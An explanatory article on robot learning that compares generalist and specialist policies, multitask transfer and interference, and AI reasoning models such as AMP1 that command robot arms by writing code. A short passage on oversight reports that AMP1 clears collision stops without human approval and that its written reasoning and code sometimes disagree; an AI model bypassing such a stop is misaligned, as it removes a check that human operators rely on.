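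The success rates are weaker evidence for specialists than the shorter delay. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the generalist only by having it copy successful attempts, but they also trained the small network with RL. The same RL training might have closed the generalist's 12-point gap in average success. They also trained each policy only once and don't fully document the number of test attempts, so part of the gap could be luck. The shorter delay is more certain because it comes from the size of the network, and the version trained only by copying has it too. Tan and colleagues do not claim that their specialist completes more tasks per hour.

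### Specialists as temporary teachers

A robot could also use a generalist for most of a job and hand over to specialists for the difficult moments, such as inserting a peg. Jiang, Xie and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Policy Patches* (2026). In a long assembly task, a small RL specialist did poorly when it controlled the whole job but succeeded every time when it controlled only the final insertion, though the arm jittered. Each further skill would also add another controller and another handover.

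They therefore tried to transfer the specialist's skill to the VLA. Fine-tuning the VLA on ten recordings of the specialist lowered success from 100% to 60%, and the VLA also copied the specialist's jitter. Its own small errors led it into situations the recordings did not cover.

Their solution, REPAIR, lets the VLA control the robot while the specialist only proposes actions. At each difficult moment the specialist suggests several action chunks, and a second network, its critic, gives each chunk a score q_i for how well it is likely to turn out. The VLA learns from all of them, with weights that favour the better ones:

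$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\hat A_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\hat A_j/\tau)}, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{q_i - \bar q}{\sigma_q}$$

Here q̄ is the mean of the scores and σ_q is their standard deviation. A smaller τ puts more weight on the best suggestion. With τ = 1, scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 give weights of about 72%, 21% and 6%. The suggestions are for situations the VLA gets into, so it also learns to recover from its own errors.

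After this training, the VLA succeeded without the specialists in all 30 trials on each of six real tasks, and its motion was smoother than with the specialists in control. Thirty successes in 30 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 88%, but the result is still a strong argument against keeping specialists on the robot. Jiang and colleagues could not have achieved it, however, without first training the specialists.

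### The dependence argument

The best-known generalists also depend on specialists for training data. Specialist agents supplied most of Gato's control data, which made up about 85% of its training data. Reed and colleagues recorded these agents during their training, and a model trained by behaviour cloning is likely to be limited by the quality of its teachers. A version of Gato trained only on Atari beat the average human score on 44 of 51 games. In the other seven, the agents that supplied the data had also scored below the average human.

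π0.7 depends on specialists less completely, since its training data are more varied. To see what the robots' own attempts contributed, Ai and colleagues trained a version without any recordings from autonomous evaluations. It did worse on all the tasks taken from the π*0.6 work, with the largest gap in throughput. However, those recordings included attempts by ordinary policies as well as by RL specialists, so the experiment doesn't show how much the specialists contributed.

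A generalist may replace specialists on the robot while its developers still need them in the laboratory. If developers must first build a specialist to produce good training recordings for every demanding new task, the single model saves them little of the work of building policies, though it does save them the work of running and updating many networks.

Specialists can also depend on generalists, since the π*0.6 specialists were fine-tuned from one. A generalist trained on specialists' recordings can outperform them, as π0.7 did in throughput on two tasks. This suggests a cycle in which a better generalist produces better specialists, whose recordings improve the next generalist. On this view, specialists are a stage in training, and the case for keeping them in deployment has to rest on speed, accuracy and testing.

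### Is Gato just a store of policies?

When Gato appeared in 2022, some machine-learning researchers argued in online forums that it did little more than copy the specialist agents it learned from. One critic compared it to a folder containing all the RL agents, plus a short program that picks which one to run. In this comparison, showing Gato a demonstration is like choosing a file, and someone still has to fine-tune a model for any task that isn't in the folder.

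The critic also proposed handling a new task by fine-tuning the specialist trained on the most similar task. This would take less compute, because the specialists were generally smaller than Gato and Gato would not need to be trained at all.

Others replied that the original policies are not always available or usable. Recordings can come from people, from search programs too slow to run on a robot, or from a simulated agent that was given the exact position of every object, which a real robot doesn't know. A network trained on the recordings can learn to do the task from camera images alone. The more important reply was that a shared network can be worthwhile even if it saves no storage, provided it makes new tasks easier to learn.

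An experiment by Reed and colleagues gives this reply some support. All the block-stacking recordings Gato was trained on showed a red block going onto a blue one. The researchers spent 2 hours and 45 minutes collecting 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, then fine-tuned Gato on these and some simulated demonstrations. The fine-tuned Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts.

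Gato's earlier training clearly helped, but a specialist that already knew how to stack red blocks on blue ones might have learned to stack blue on green just as quickly, so this result doesn't answer the critic. A fair test would give both models the same demonstrations. On other new tasks, Gato's results were mixed. π0.7 folded laundry on a robot for which it had no folding data, which is a better reply because it had no stored policy for that robot and task to retrieve.

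### Generalists without specialist teachers

The arguments from reaction time and testing hold whether or not the generalist learned from specialists. The argument that generalists depend on specialists would be much weaker if one generalist could practise many tasks and improve at all of them without a specialist for each.

In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a single policy controlled 16 two-armed robots on eight real tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea. It learned from the robots' pooled attempts and occasional human corrections, and was rewarded only for success. After practice that typically lasted a few hours, its average success rate was 95%, with the largest gains on the tasks that took several minutes. This is good evidence that RL doesn't have to produce a separate specialist for each task. But the policy had practised all eight tasks,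 so the result doesn't show that this practice would help it with a ninth.

Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, tested that directly and found that RL on a varied set of tasks also improved performance on tasks that were not practised. The gain grew with the number and variety of practice tasks. They caution that the new tasks must be related to the practised ones, so a task unlike any of them may still need a specialist to teach it.

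## The case for a general reasoning model that commands the robot

A third view is that a general-purpose AI model, the kind that answers questions and writes software, should command the robot directly. The single-model and specialist views, by contrast, both assume that a robot has to learn its movements from recordings or practice. Bagherieh and colleagues tested the third view with models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. In their system, AMP1 (AMP stands for "agentic manipulation policy"), the model looks at the scene, writes a short program that moves the arm, checks the result and writes the next program.

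The argument for this approach is that robots often fail because they misjudge a situation, rather than because they move badly. To sort every tool except the hammer, a robot has to recognise the hammer. If a bowl is upside down and too wide for the gripper, the robot has to find another way to move it. General models can already reason about such problems, and they are improving for reasons unrelated to robotics. Replacing Opus 4.5 with the newer Opus 5.5 in AMP1, with nothing else changed, raised the success rate from 35.2% to 82.8% on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks. AMP1 used no robot demonstrations with either model.

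On this view, even a VLA that can do many tasks is a specialist, because it was trained for robot control. Bagherieh and colleagues also call world-action models specialists; these models predict how the scene will change along with the robot's actions. Google DeepMind uses the term differently, giving its VLA and its reasoning model each "a specialist role" in a larger system. Apple's researchers report that a generalist beat specialists, but those specialists were two robot policies that can each do many tasks. The comparison included no policy trained for a single task, such as the espresso-making version of π*0.6.

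### What the model sees and commands

A harness is the software that connects the model to the robot. In AMP1's harness, the model writes Python code to request the information it needs, such as camera images, distances to surfaces, the position of the gripper, or a list of the objects in view with their sizes and locations. The model sees an image only when its code displays one. The Python session stays open for the whole episode, so later programs can reuse earlier measurements and functions.

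To move the arm, the model writes a list of waypoints. Each one gives a position and orientation for the gripper, an arrival time, and whether the gripper should be open or closed. The harness has no function for choosing a grasp, so the model has to work one out from the shape of the object. The harness then fills in the path between waypoints:

$$p(t) = p_{i-1} + \sigma(u)\,(p_i - p_{i-1}), \qquad u = \frac{t - t_{i-1}}{t_i - t_{i-1}}$$

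Here p_i is the position of waypoint i, t_i is its arrival time, and u is the fraction of the travel time that has passed. The function σ, whose standard form is 10u³ − 15u⁴ + 6u⁵, rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the arm starts and stops gently. If the gripper has two seconds to travel 20 centimetres, it covers only about 2 centimetres in the first half second and 10 by the end of the first second.

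Conventional control software converts each point on the path into joint angles. If a point is out of reach or a joint would have to turn too fast, the harness rejects the whole movement and tells the model why, so the model can revise the plan. The harness does not reject a path for leading to a collision, but the model can request a collision check. On the real robot, a reflex built into the arm's controller stops the motion when the forces on the arm get too high. The model can then try again after asking the controller to clear the error.

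In one simulated episode, AMP1 took eight turns to put a banana in a bowl. The model read the instruction and looked at the scene, then measured the banana and planned a grasp across its width. A collision check showed that the fingers would touch the table, so the model raised the grasp slightly. During the lift, the gripper's position reading changed from 0.28 to 0.55, and the model inferred that the banana had slipped or turned. It located the bowl again, estimated that the banana now hung about 7 centimetres below the gripper, and carried it high enough to clear the rim.

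### Memory between episodes

AMP1 normally carries nothing over from one episode to the next. Bagherieh and colleagues also built a version with a folder that the model reads at the start of each episode. The folder usually holds notes on what worked and a library of useful code. The network's weights never change.

They tested this version on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms. The model practised each task in rounds of four episodes, up to 48 in total, and its only feedback was whether each attempt had succeeded. After every round, one copy of the model compared the attempts and updated the folder. In one task, the robot has to stand a mahjong tile the right way up at the end of a row, but the instruction doesn't mention which way up it goes. The model worked out which end was the top by comparing the final images from a success and a failure, and recorded it.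 After one more round, which added a rule about when to open the gripper, the success rate on new layouts was 100%, up from 10% before practice.

Practice raised the success rate over all 42 tasks from 26.4% to 84.1%, compared with 68.9% for the best entry on the public leaderboard. A single run of practice would probably do a little worse, because the researchers ran the practice five times for each task and kept the best result, which they chose using different layouts from those in the final test. In a separate experiment, the model attempted each task once, in random order, with one folder for all of them. Its success rate rose to 57.6%, and it improved even on tasks it had not yet attempted, because notes about the robot's limits and code for grasping are useful across tasks.

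Other models can also use the folder. Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, succeeded 19.8% of the time with its own notes and 42.7% with notes written by Opus 5.5. The folder has an advantage over fine-tuning for correcting a robot, since a person can open it, find a bad rule and delete it.

### Four failures in 108 trials

For the real-world test, Bagherieh and colleagues designed twelve tasks and ran each nine times, three times on each of three copies of the same robot. The copies differed in background, camera calibration and wear. They compared AMP1, which used Opus 5.5, with π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action, a world-action model from Black Forest Labs.

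| System | Successes in 108 trials | Failures | Failures compared with AMP1 | Compared with AMP1 without error recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 30 | 78 | 19.5 times | 5.6 times |
| FLUX 3 Action | 49 | 59 | 14.8 times | 4.2 times |
| AMP1 without error recovery | 94 | 14 | 3.5 times | – |
| AMP1 | 104 | 4 | – | – |

AMP1 failed four of 108 trials, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.0% to 9.2% for its true failure rate. At the upper end, π0.5's measured failure rate would be about eight times AMP1's instead of twenty times. All four failures came from two tasks, pouring cubes onto a plate and moving an upside-down bowl, so a different choice of twelve tasks could easily change the result.

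Error recovery matters more than chance here. If the arm's controller reported an error, the trial was over for π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action, but AMP1 could clear the error and carry on. AMP1 packed cans into a bin in nine out of nine trials with this ability and three out of nine without it. Recovering from a collision takes some reasoning, because the model has to find another way to do the task. But a few lines of ordinary code could also clear the error for a VLA, and some of its trials might then succeed. The fairer comparison is therefore with the 14 failures, and AMP1 is still well ahead.

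The researchers gave both competitors the camera views they take as input, and placed the cameras roughly as in the competitors' training data. They describe no fine-tuning on the twelve tasks. AMP1 had no task training either, so this is a fair test of how a robot handles a new task without preparation. It is weak evidence of what a VLA can do with preparation. In the peg-in-hole test by Tan and colleagues, fine-tuning nearly doubled π0.5's success rate. π0.5 is also an older model, and the twelve-task test did not include π0.7 or Gemini Robotics 2.5.

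AMP1's lead was largest on tasks that required reasoning or memory. Both AMP1 and FLUX 3 Action succeeded in all nine attempts at putting a cube to the left of a bowl, but only AMP1 could cover cubes with cups and then uncover the yellow one, which it did every time.

AMP1 also did well in simulation. On RoboLab-120, AMP1 with Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 85.6% of episodes, while the best VLA and the best world-action model on the leaderboard reached 49.2% and 42.9%. With vague instructions, AMP1 still succeeded 84.0% of the time, while π0.5 fell from 28.0% to 15.2%. On the three sets of simulated tests in CaP-Gym, AMP1 succeeded in 95.2% of episodes in the set that moves objects around and changes the instructions, all 700 episodes of one-armed and two-armed tasks, and 48 of 50 episodes in a simulated home. Depth measurements explain only a small part of these results, since AMP1 with Opus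 5.5 still succeeded in 75.8% of RoboLab episodes using only ordinary camera images.

Bagherieh and colleagues blame the benchmark for 121 of the 173 RoboLab failures with Gemini 4 Argon. This is reasonable for 44 of them, where the automatic checker rejected a result that satisfied the instruction. In the other 77, the object was too wide, heavy or awkward for a normal grasp. It makes sense to keep counting those as failures, because homes also contain large pomegranates and heavy drills.

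They also conclude that the choice of model matters far more than the harness. That holds for the variations they tried, but their comparison with Astranomy, a similar system from NVIDIA, suggests that a poor harness can make a good model perform badly. On the same 30 RoboLab tasks, with the same Opus 5.5, Astranomy succeeded 25.3% of the time and AMP1 84.7%, a larger gap than the one between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5. Astranomy asks the model for one small movement at a time and doesn't let it run code.

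### A planner that commands a VLA

A general model can plan the job and leave the movements to a VLA, as in the layered system that Shi and colleagues built, so it doesn't have to work out coordinates. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) describes such a planner for Google's robots, and *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents its successor (ER stands for embodied reasoning). Developers give ER 2 a list of tools, which can include a VLA, a navigation system and Google Search. ER 2 divides a request into steps, calls the VLA for each one and uses video to check whether the step has worked. It then moves on or tries again. It plans the next step while the robot is still moving, so the robot doesn't have to pause. A person can also do the planner's job, as when someone coached π0.7 through loading an air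 fryer.

Knowing when a step is finished is one of the hard parts of commanding a robot. Hansen and Xu had ER 2 assign video frames to five levels of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and it chose the right level 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It was 91.3% accurate at finding the moment when a key event occurs, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. A one-second error hardly matters when a robot is tying a trash bag, but it can make a cup overflow when the robot is pouring coffee.

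The VLA limits what the planner can achieve. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* gives Google DeepMind's success rates for the Franka Duo, including 78.9% for sorting tools into kits and 89.6% for precise insertion. At 89.6%, a job with five insertions would succeed without a retry only 58% of the time. If the planner noticed every failed insertion, and one retry was as likely to work as the first attempt, the job would succeed about 95% of the time. Much of the planner's value therefore depends on how well it detects failures and whether those failures damage anything.

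Developers also need to know which of the two models caused a failure. Hansen and Xu tested ER 2 with a real VLA, with a simulated one, and with a person controlling the robot remotely in place of the VLA. If the job still fails with a skilled person at the controls, the planner is the likely cause. ER 2 did better than the previous version in all three tests.

### Are readable commands easier to oversee?

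People can also read a reasoning model's commands. "Put the knife in the drawer" is easy to check before the arm moves, whereas a VLA's action chunk is hundreds of numbers. The planner can refuse unsafe actions too. Parada describes a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when unsure. Hansen and Xu report that in Google DeepMind's tests, ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear.

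But a readable command to a VLA doesn't determine the motion. "Put the glass on the shelf" is the same command whether the arm goes around a person's hand or into it, because the VLA sets the path, speed and force. A supervisor who reads only the commands would approve it in both cases. The command log would also look the same for an insertion that worked and one that jammed, unless the planner detected the jam.

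AMP1's commands fix the whole path before the arm moves, so a program can check it against a speed limit or a forbidden zone. But a person can't tell from a list of coordinates whether the arm will clear someone's hand, and the actual motion can differ from the plan. Most of AMP1's difficulties in the real trials came from collisions with the table, the bins or the robot itself, partly because the camera calibration was imperfect and the planning software left out the robot's cables and camera mounts.

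The model's written reasoning is most useful after something has gone wrong. Bagherieh and colleagues could see that AMP1 left a green spoon out of a pot because the model had taken it for a soup ladle. A VLA that left the spoon behind would give no explanation. However, the reasoning and the code contain different information. In 34% of RoboLab episodes, the model's reasoning mentioned grasping an object by its handle or stem, but this skill did not appear in the code. A supervisor would have to compare the two to know whether the arm was about to do what the model had described. Apple's researchers did not measure how often the reasoning and the code disagree.

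AMP1 with Opus 5.5 made about 35 model calls per RoboLab episode, and Parada describes jobs in which ER 2 makes hundreds of decisions in several minutes. No one could approve each one, so in practice other software would do most of the checking, and people would read the log afterwards.

Error recovery creates a separate problem for oversight. When a collision stops the arm, a person could step in to see what happened, but AMP1 can clear the stop without human approval. This helped it succeed in more trials. It also removes a safeguard, which matters more if a general agent might exceed its authorised scope. An operator could require approval after each collision, though this would cause more interruptions.

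### Delay, cost and contact

AMP1's successful trials took 280 seconds on average, and the robot spent 211 of them waiting for the model and its supporting software. Movement took the other 69 seconds, compared with 62 for π0.5 and 44 for FLUX 3 Action, although each average covers a different mix of tasks. The delay had no effect on AMP1's success rates because the simulators paused while the model reasoned, and the five-minute limit in the real trials counted only execution time.

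With Opus 5.5, a RoboLab episode cost $1.39 on average, or about four cents per model call. If an episode on a real robot cost the same, AMP1's 20 completions an hour in the cube-and-banana task would cost about $28 an hour. Astranomy, which calls the model for every small movement, cost $36.40 per episode with GPT-6 Astra. Bagherieh and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of capability falls roughly tenfold each year, which would bring $1.39 down to 14 cents in a year. But a cheaper model isn't necessarily faster, and controlling the robot requires speed as well as a low price.

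Contact is harder to handle. The model cannot revise a movement while the arm is making it, and the tests mostly involved stationary objects. If the real trials needed about as many model calls as the simulated ones, each call took around six seconds. The small specialist that Tan and colleagues trained to insert a peg reacted in 22 milliseconds. When a plug starts to slip, a general model can work out afterwards what went wrong, but a faster system has to respond as it happens.

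Bagherieh and colleagues suggest that the general model could write fast controllers that run on the robot, or that recordings of AMP1 could be used to train a compact policy. The second option would bring back a learned policy, with a general model in place of the human demonstrator. Google already uses a general model to help train its VLA. According to IT之家's *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型*, Gemini 4 Argon generated thousands of simulated practice episodes for Gemini Robotics 2.5 and helped researchers use video recordings to find the causes of failures. A six-second response time is not a problem for this work, because no robot has to wait for the response.

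## Does training on many tasks help or hurt each one?

A network trained to fold shirts, make espresso and stack blocks may fold shirts better than one trained only to fold shirts (transfer), or worse (interference). Transfer and interference can occur in the same network at the same time, and a success rate measures only their net effect.

### How other tasks can help

Much of what a robot policy has to learn is the same across tasks. To fold a shirt or load a dishwasher, the network has to work out from camera pixels where the objects and grippers are, and when to close the gripper. Researchers call these reusable internal results features. A network trained only on 50 recordings of a new task has to learn all its features from them. A network that has already trained on hundreds of tasks has most of the features it needs, so it needs the 50 recordings only to learn what is specific to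 the new task.

Training on other tasks also exposes the network to more varied situations, which should reduce the compounding errors of behaviour cloning. Demonstrations of pouring coffee may never include a cup lying on its side, but demonstrations of clearing a table probably do. If this kind of transfer matters, training on many tasks should help most when the test conditions differ from those in the task's own demonstrations.

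### How other tasks can get in the way

Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce its loss. Each step moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient, which measures how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. Two tasks conflict when a step that reduces the loss on one raises it on the other.

Take a network with only two weights. The first, x, determines how well the robot locates objects, and its best value is 1 for every task. The second, y, sets the strength of the grip. Packing eggs requires a light grip, at −2, and lifting pans a firm one, at +2:

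$$L_{\text{eggs}} = \tfrac12 (x-1)^2 + \tfrac12 (y+2)^2, \qquad L_{\text{pans}} = \tfrac12 (x-1)^2 + \tfrac12 (y-2)^2$$

If both weights start at zero, each loss is 2.5. The gradient is (−1, 2) for eggs and (−1, −2) for pans. After a small step of size η that trains only on eggs, the loss on pans changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{pans}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{eggs}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{pans}} = -\eta\,(1 - 4) = 3\eta$$

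The dot product of the two gradients is negative, so the step for eggs makes the model worse at pans. With η = 0.1, the step moves the weights to (0.1, −0.2), which lowers the loss on eggs to about 2.03 and raises the loss on pans to about 2.83.

Training on both tasks equally averages the two gradients to (−1, 0), so the changes to the grip cancel out and only x improves. Training ends at x = 1 and y = 0, where the shared network has learned to find eggs and pans but grips both wrongly. Its loss is 2 on each task, whereas two separate networks would each reach zero.

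A slightly larger network would avoid the problem. Suppose a third weight, z, adds to the grip when the instruction mentions pans and subtracts from it when the instruction mentions eggs. With x = 1, y = 0 and z = 2, both losses are zero. The gradients at the start become (−1, 2, −2) and (−1, −2, −2), and their product is now +1, so a step that helps one task also helps the other. The conflict arose because the smaller network lacked the capacity to represent both behaviours. But the third weight works only if the network can distinguish the tasks by their instructions. If it can't, the conflict returns however large the network is.

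Pooling tasks can also hurt performance even when the tasks don't conflict. A training run contains a fixed number of examples, so each added task leaves fewer for the others. A network might make worse espresso only because it was trained on fewer examples of making it.

### Learning a new task from a few demonstrations

In 2022 Reed and colleagues removed four tasks from Gato's training data to test whether training on the remaining data would help it learn them. The tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart, an assembly task for a simulated arm, collecting apples in a 3D world, and the Atari game Boxing. They used a version with 364 million parameters to save computing power. They fine-tuned it on a limited number of demonstrations of each task, because its context was too short for a demonstration in the prompt to be informative.

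"A Generalist Agent" compared four starting points for learning a task held out of training: a network trained on all the remaining data, one trained only on the same family of tasks (such as the other Atari games), one trained only on text and images, and one with random weights. For the pole and assembly tasks, neither of which uses camera images, training on everything worked best and training on the same family came second, though the difference was small for assembly. Training only on text and images gave no benefit over random weights for the pole task and made the assembly result worse.

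The apple task does use images, and the text-and-image training helped there. Reed and colleagues attribute this to the natural look of its scenes. Training on other tasks from the same family already brought the score near the maximum, so the rest of the data could add little. For Boxing, no pretraining helped, and the network with random weights seemed to do best. Reed and colleagues suspect the game looks too different from the other data. They also cite earlier research that found large differences among Atari games in visuals, controls and strategy, which may be why even the other games didn't help.

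On this evidence, transfer depends on whether tasks have similar inputs and actions. The block-stacking test, in which Gato learned to stack blue on green far better than a network trained from scratch, fits this pattern. The other network consistently moved towards the blue block and sometimes got it on top of the green one, but almost never left a stable stack. It had learned which block to move but lacked precision, which Gato could learn from hundreds of thousands of recordings of almost the same movement. This is transfer between closely related tasks, and it doesn't show that Atari games or web text contributed anything.

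*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, is a larger and better controlled test. Toyota trained a generalist policy, which it calls a large behaviour model, on about 1,700 hours of recorded demonstrations of many tasks. About a third of the data came from 532 tasks recorded in-house, and the rest came from public robot datasets. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each test task and compared it with a network of the same design trained only on that task.

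Few robotics experiments take the precautions used in the 1,800 real-world trials. The testers did not know which policy was controlling the robot, and the policies ran in random order. An image of the desired starting scene, laid over the live camera view, helped the testers put the objects back in the same places each time.

Five of the real tasks were long jobs that were new to the pretrained network, such as setting a breakfast table, installing a bicycle brake rotor, and coring and slicing an apple. On the breakfast table, the pretrained network fine-tuned on only 15% of the demonstrations did better than the network trained from scratch on all of them. Across all their experiments, the Toyota researchers estimate that pretraining cut the data needed for a new task by a factor of three to five.

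The advantage is less clear for complete successes. The fine-tuned copies completed clearly more of the steps on four of the five new real-world tasks, but had a clearly higher success rate on only two. The tests may have missed some differences, because with 50 trials per policy and success rates near 50%, a gap has to reach about 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Many robotics papers use far fewer trials, and the Toyota researchers warn that some may be measuring noise.

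Their results also support the idea that varied situations help. On 16 simulated tasks included in the pretraining, the fine-tuned copies clearly beat the single-task networks on three under familiar conditions, and on ten when the researchers changed the lighting, textures and camera positions.

Pretraining didn't always help. Under each set of conditions, the fine-tuned copy did clearly worse than the single-task network on one of the 16 tasks. On one of these tasks, turning a cup upside down, the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts. The pretrained network did much better on that task before fine-tuning, so training on many tasks together can't be the only cause of the poor result.

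### Variety or volume?

Adding tasks usually adds data too, so a gain from pooling could come from the volume of recordings rather than their variety. Ai and colleagues tried to separate the two with π0.7. They trained one version without the fifth of their robot data with the most diverse tasks, and another without a random fifth, so both had the same amount of data.

They tested both versions on short tasks for which they had not deliberately collected recordings, chosen from a set that includes scooping rice and wiping headphones. The version trained without the diverse fifth of the training data did substantially worse on every task. Removing a random fifth did much less harm.

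This is good evidence that the choice of recordings matters as well as their number. It is weaker evidence for variety itself, because the most diverse recordings may also have included the tasks most similar to the test tasks. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that in a dataset of this size they can't be sure which tasks are truly new. Their test also measures performance on unfamiliar tasks, so it doesn't show whether recordings of laundry make π0.7 better at making espresso. Variety in quality can also hurt performance, since weaker recordings without quality labels sometimes made the model worse at folding clothes.

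Korniak and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy, starting from π0.5, on different numbers of simulated tasks. Every task was to pick up a named object in a household scene. The smallest experiment used one task and the largest used 144 (12 objects, each in 12 scenes). The policy practised each task 200 times, in ten rounds of 20 attempts.

Practice on a single task made the policy worse at picking up unfamiliar objects, but practice on more tasks made it better. The largest improvements over the starting policy were 58 percentage points for familiar objects in new scenes and 39 points for new objects. These gains came from methods that train a critic to score proposed actions. Fine-tuning the policy on its own successful attempts helped far less with new tasks.

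A policy that practises 144 tasks makes 28,800 attempts, compared with 200 for a policy that practises one, so variety and volume rise together here too. But Korniak and colleagues found that more attempts at the same tasks added little. They also compared practising with one object in a growing number of scenes to practising with a growing number of objects in one scene each. Adding objects improved results for both new objects and new scenes, but adding scenes, even up to 16, hardly helped with new objects. A fork requires the same grasp in a new kitchen, while a new object may require a grasp that the policy has never practised.

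The new objects that the model got better at handling tended to resemble objects in its training data. It improved with forks and knives once training included spatulas, which require a similar grasp, and with atomisers after the researchers added soap dispensers and salt shakers.

The results for wine bottles show interference more directly. The method that updated the policy's weights using the critic did best overall, but after practice on 144 tasks the updated policy picked up wine bottles only 12% of the time, well below the starting policy. Another method, which left the weights unchanged and used the critic only to choose among 32 actions the policy proposed, succeeded 44% of the time. The starting policy could therefore produce good grasps for wine bottles, and changing its weights to suit other objects had damaged that ability.

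A separate test had a similar result. Fine-tuning all of π0.5 on its successful attempts lowered its success on unfamiliar objects by 10.6 points. Fine-tuning only the action expert lowered it by 2.2 points, but the policy also improved much less on the tasks it practised. In LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks that differ more from one another, practice on some tasks did not improve performance on the others and only made the policy forget.

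### Tasks that already have plenty of data

When a task has plenty of recordings, shared features matter less, because the network could have learned them from that task alone. Atari is the clearest case in which pooling appears to hurt. The Atari-only network that Reed and colleagues trained, which was as large as Gato itself, beat the average human score in 44 of its 51 games, while Gato did so in 23. (Multi-Game Decision Transformer, another model trained only on Atari, also far outscored later generalists on these games, though it used a different training method.)

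Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato might do better, which would mean the problem is too little capacity. They trained Gato in three sizes, and the larger ones scored higher after the same amount of training. But a larger Atari-only network might improve just as much, in which case the gap between them would remain.

The networks also differed in how much Atari data they trained on. The 51 games made up only 9.5% of Gato's training batches, and other Atari games brought the total to about a fifth. In a run as long as Gato's, an Atari-only network would train on the 51 games about ten times as often. Gato still made roughly 40 passes through the recordings of these games, training on about 50 billion tokens from a set of 1.26 billion. More passes may or may not have helped, so the experiment doesn't show whether Gato lost 21 games because of conflicting tasks, too little network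 capacity or too little training on Atari.

The number of tasks is unlikely to be the problem by itself. Reed and colleagues also trained a network with 79 million parameters, a fifteenth of Gato's size, on all 50 Meta-World tasks, which use the same simulated arm. Trained on recordings from 50 separate experts, one for each task, the network succeeded 96.6% of the time on average. The 51 Atari games have different rules and graphics, so they are much harder to combine with everything else Gato had to learn.

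In *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) compared training one network on all their domains with training a separate network for each domain, using the same number of training updates. Their Generalist Embodied Agent, built at Apple and Georgia Tech, controlled robot arms, played video games and operated phone apps. For this comparison they used a small version with about 500 million parameters and 32% of their data.

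| Domain | Trained on all domains | Trained on this domain only | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALVIN (robot arm at a table) | 48.0 | 35.5 | 12.5 |
| BabyAI (navigation in a grid) | 84.7 | 82.1 | 2.6 |
| Habitat Pick (mobile robot) | 57.0 | 54.5 | 2.5 |
| AndroidControl (phone apps) | 50.5 | 48.9 | 1.6 |
| Procgen (video games) | 24.5 | 23.7 | 0.8 |

The figures are success rates in percent, except for Procgen, where they are percentages of an expert's score. Performance did not drop in any domain, even though the pooled network spent only part of its training on each. But with around 200 test episodes per domain, only the gain on CALVIN is clearly larger than chance variation.

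Szot and colleagues attribute the small gains on phone apps and video games to a lack of overlap with the other domains, where most of the data involved robot arms. That doesn't explain why Habitat Pick, where a robot also has to grasp objects, gained no more than a grid game. The amount of data may be part of the reason, since the full dataset contained only 18,000 recordings for CALVIN, compared with 50,000 for Habitat Pick.

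Pretraining on images and text mattered far more than pooling the control data. When the same network started from random weights, its success rate on CALVIN fell from 48% to zero. Starting with only the pretrained image encoder worked better than starting with only the pretrained language model in all five domains. This fits the Gato results, where pretraining on text and images helped with the natural-looking apple task but not with the two tasks that had no images. Much of the benefit of starting from a general model may therefore come from learning to interpret images, which doesn't require recordings from other robots.

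The Toyota study also tested the pooled network without any fine-tuning. In eight comparisons on real robots, it matched the single-task network in five and was clearly worse in three. On the 16 simulated tasks under familiar conditions, it was better on three and worse on four. One network could therefore perform many tasks nearly as well as separate networks, but pooling alone gave no consistent gain. The improvement came after a copy of the network was fine-tuned for each task.

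The Toyota researchers think part of the problem was that the network didn't follow language reliably. It had a small language encoder, and some versions carried out tasks nobody had asked for. This is the eggs-and-pans problem with a third weight that the network can't use properly. A fine-tuned copy has only one task, so understanding the instruction matters much less. The researchers report promising early signs that larger VLAs have less of this trouble.

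Some of the gap may also arise because the pretrained model saw few examples of each task. Pretraining processed about 123 million examples. Even if all of them had come from Toyota's own 532 tasks, it would have averaged about 231,000 per task, while each single-task network for the real robot processed 32 million. Fine-tuning adds 9.6 million examples of the chosen task, so it could have made up for the missing training, removed the need to follow instructions, or both.

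A coding mistake during pretraining applied scaling meant for one dataset to some recordings from another. The researchers found the mistake only after the real-world trials, which they did not repeat. In a smaller simulated test, a corrected network did about the same under familiar conditions and better under changed ones, so the pooled network may be somewhat better than its real-world results suggest.

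Korniak and colleagues also found that policies that practised a single task did slightly better on that task. But with the same amount of practice data, one run on 16 tasks achieved a similar improvement to 16 separate runs, using 2.9 times fewer training steps. A developer with many tasks may well accept a small loss on each for that saving.

### When to pool, and how to find the cause of a loss

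Pooling makes most sense for a developer who has few recordings of the target task but many of similar movements, and who can fine-tune the trained model. When the Toyota researchers fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations for new simulated tasks, each increase in pretraining data, from a quarter of their in-house tasks up to all of them plus the public datasets, improved the result. With many more demonstrations of the target task, a smaller pretraining set could be enough. Pooling is most likely to hurt when a task already has ample data and looks unlike the others, or when the network can't reliably identify which task it should perform.

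If a network trained on many tasks does worse than one trained on a single task, the remedy depends on the cause. If no setting of the network's weights performs every task well, a larger network helps. If such a setting exists but training doesn't reach it, the developer may need to change the training method, give each task some weights of its own, or give the network a clearer signal of which task it is doing.

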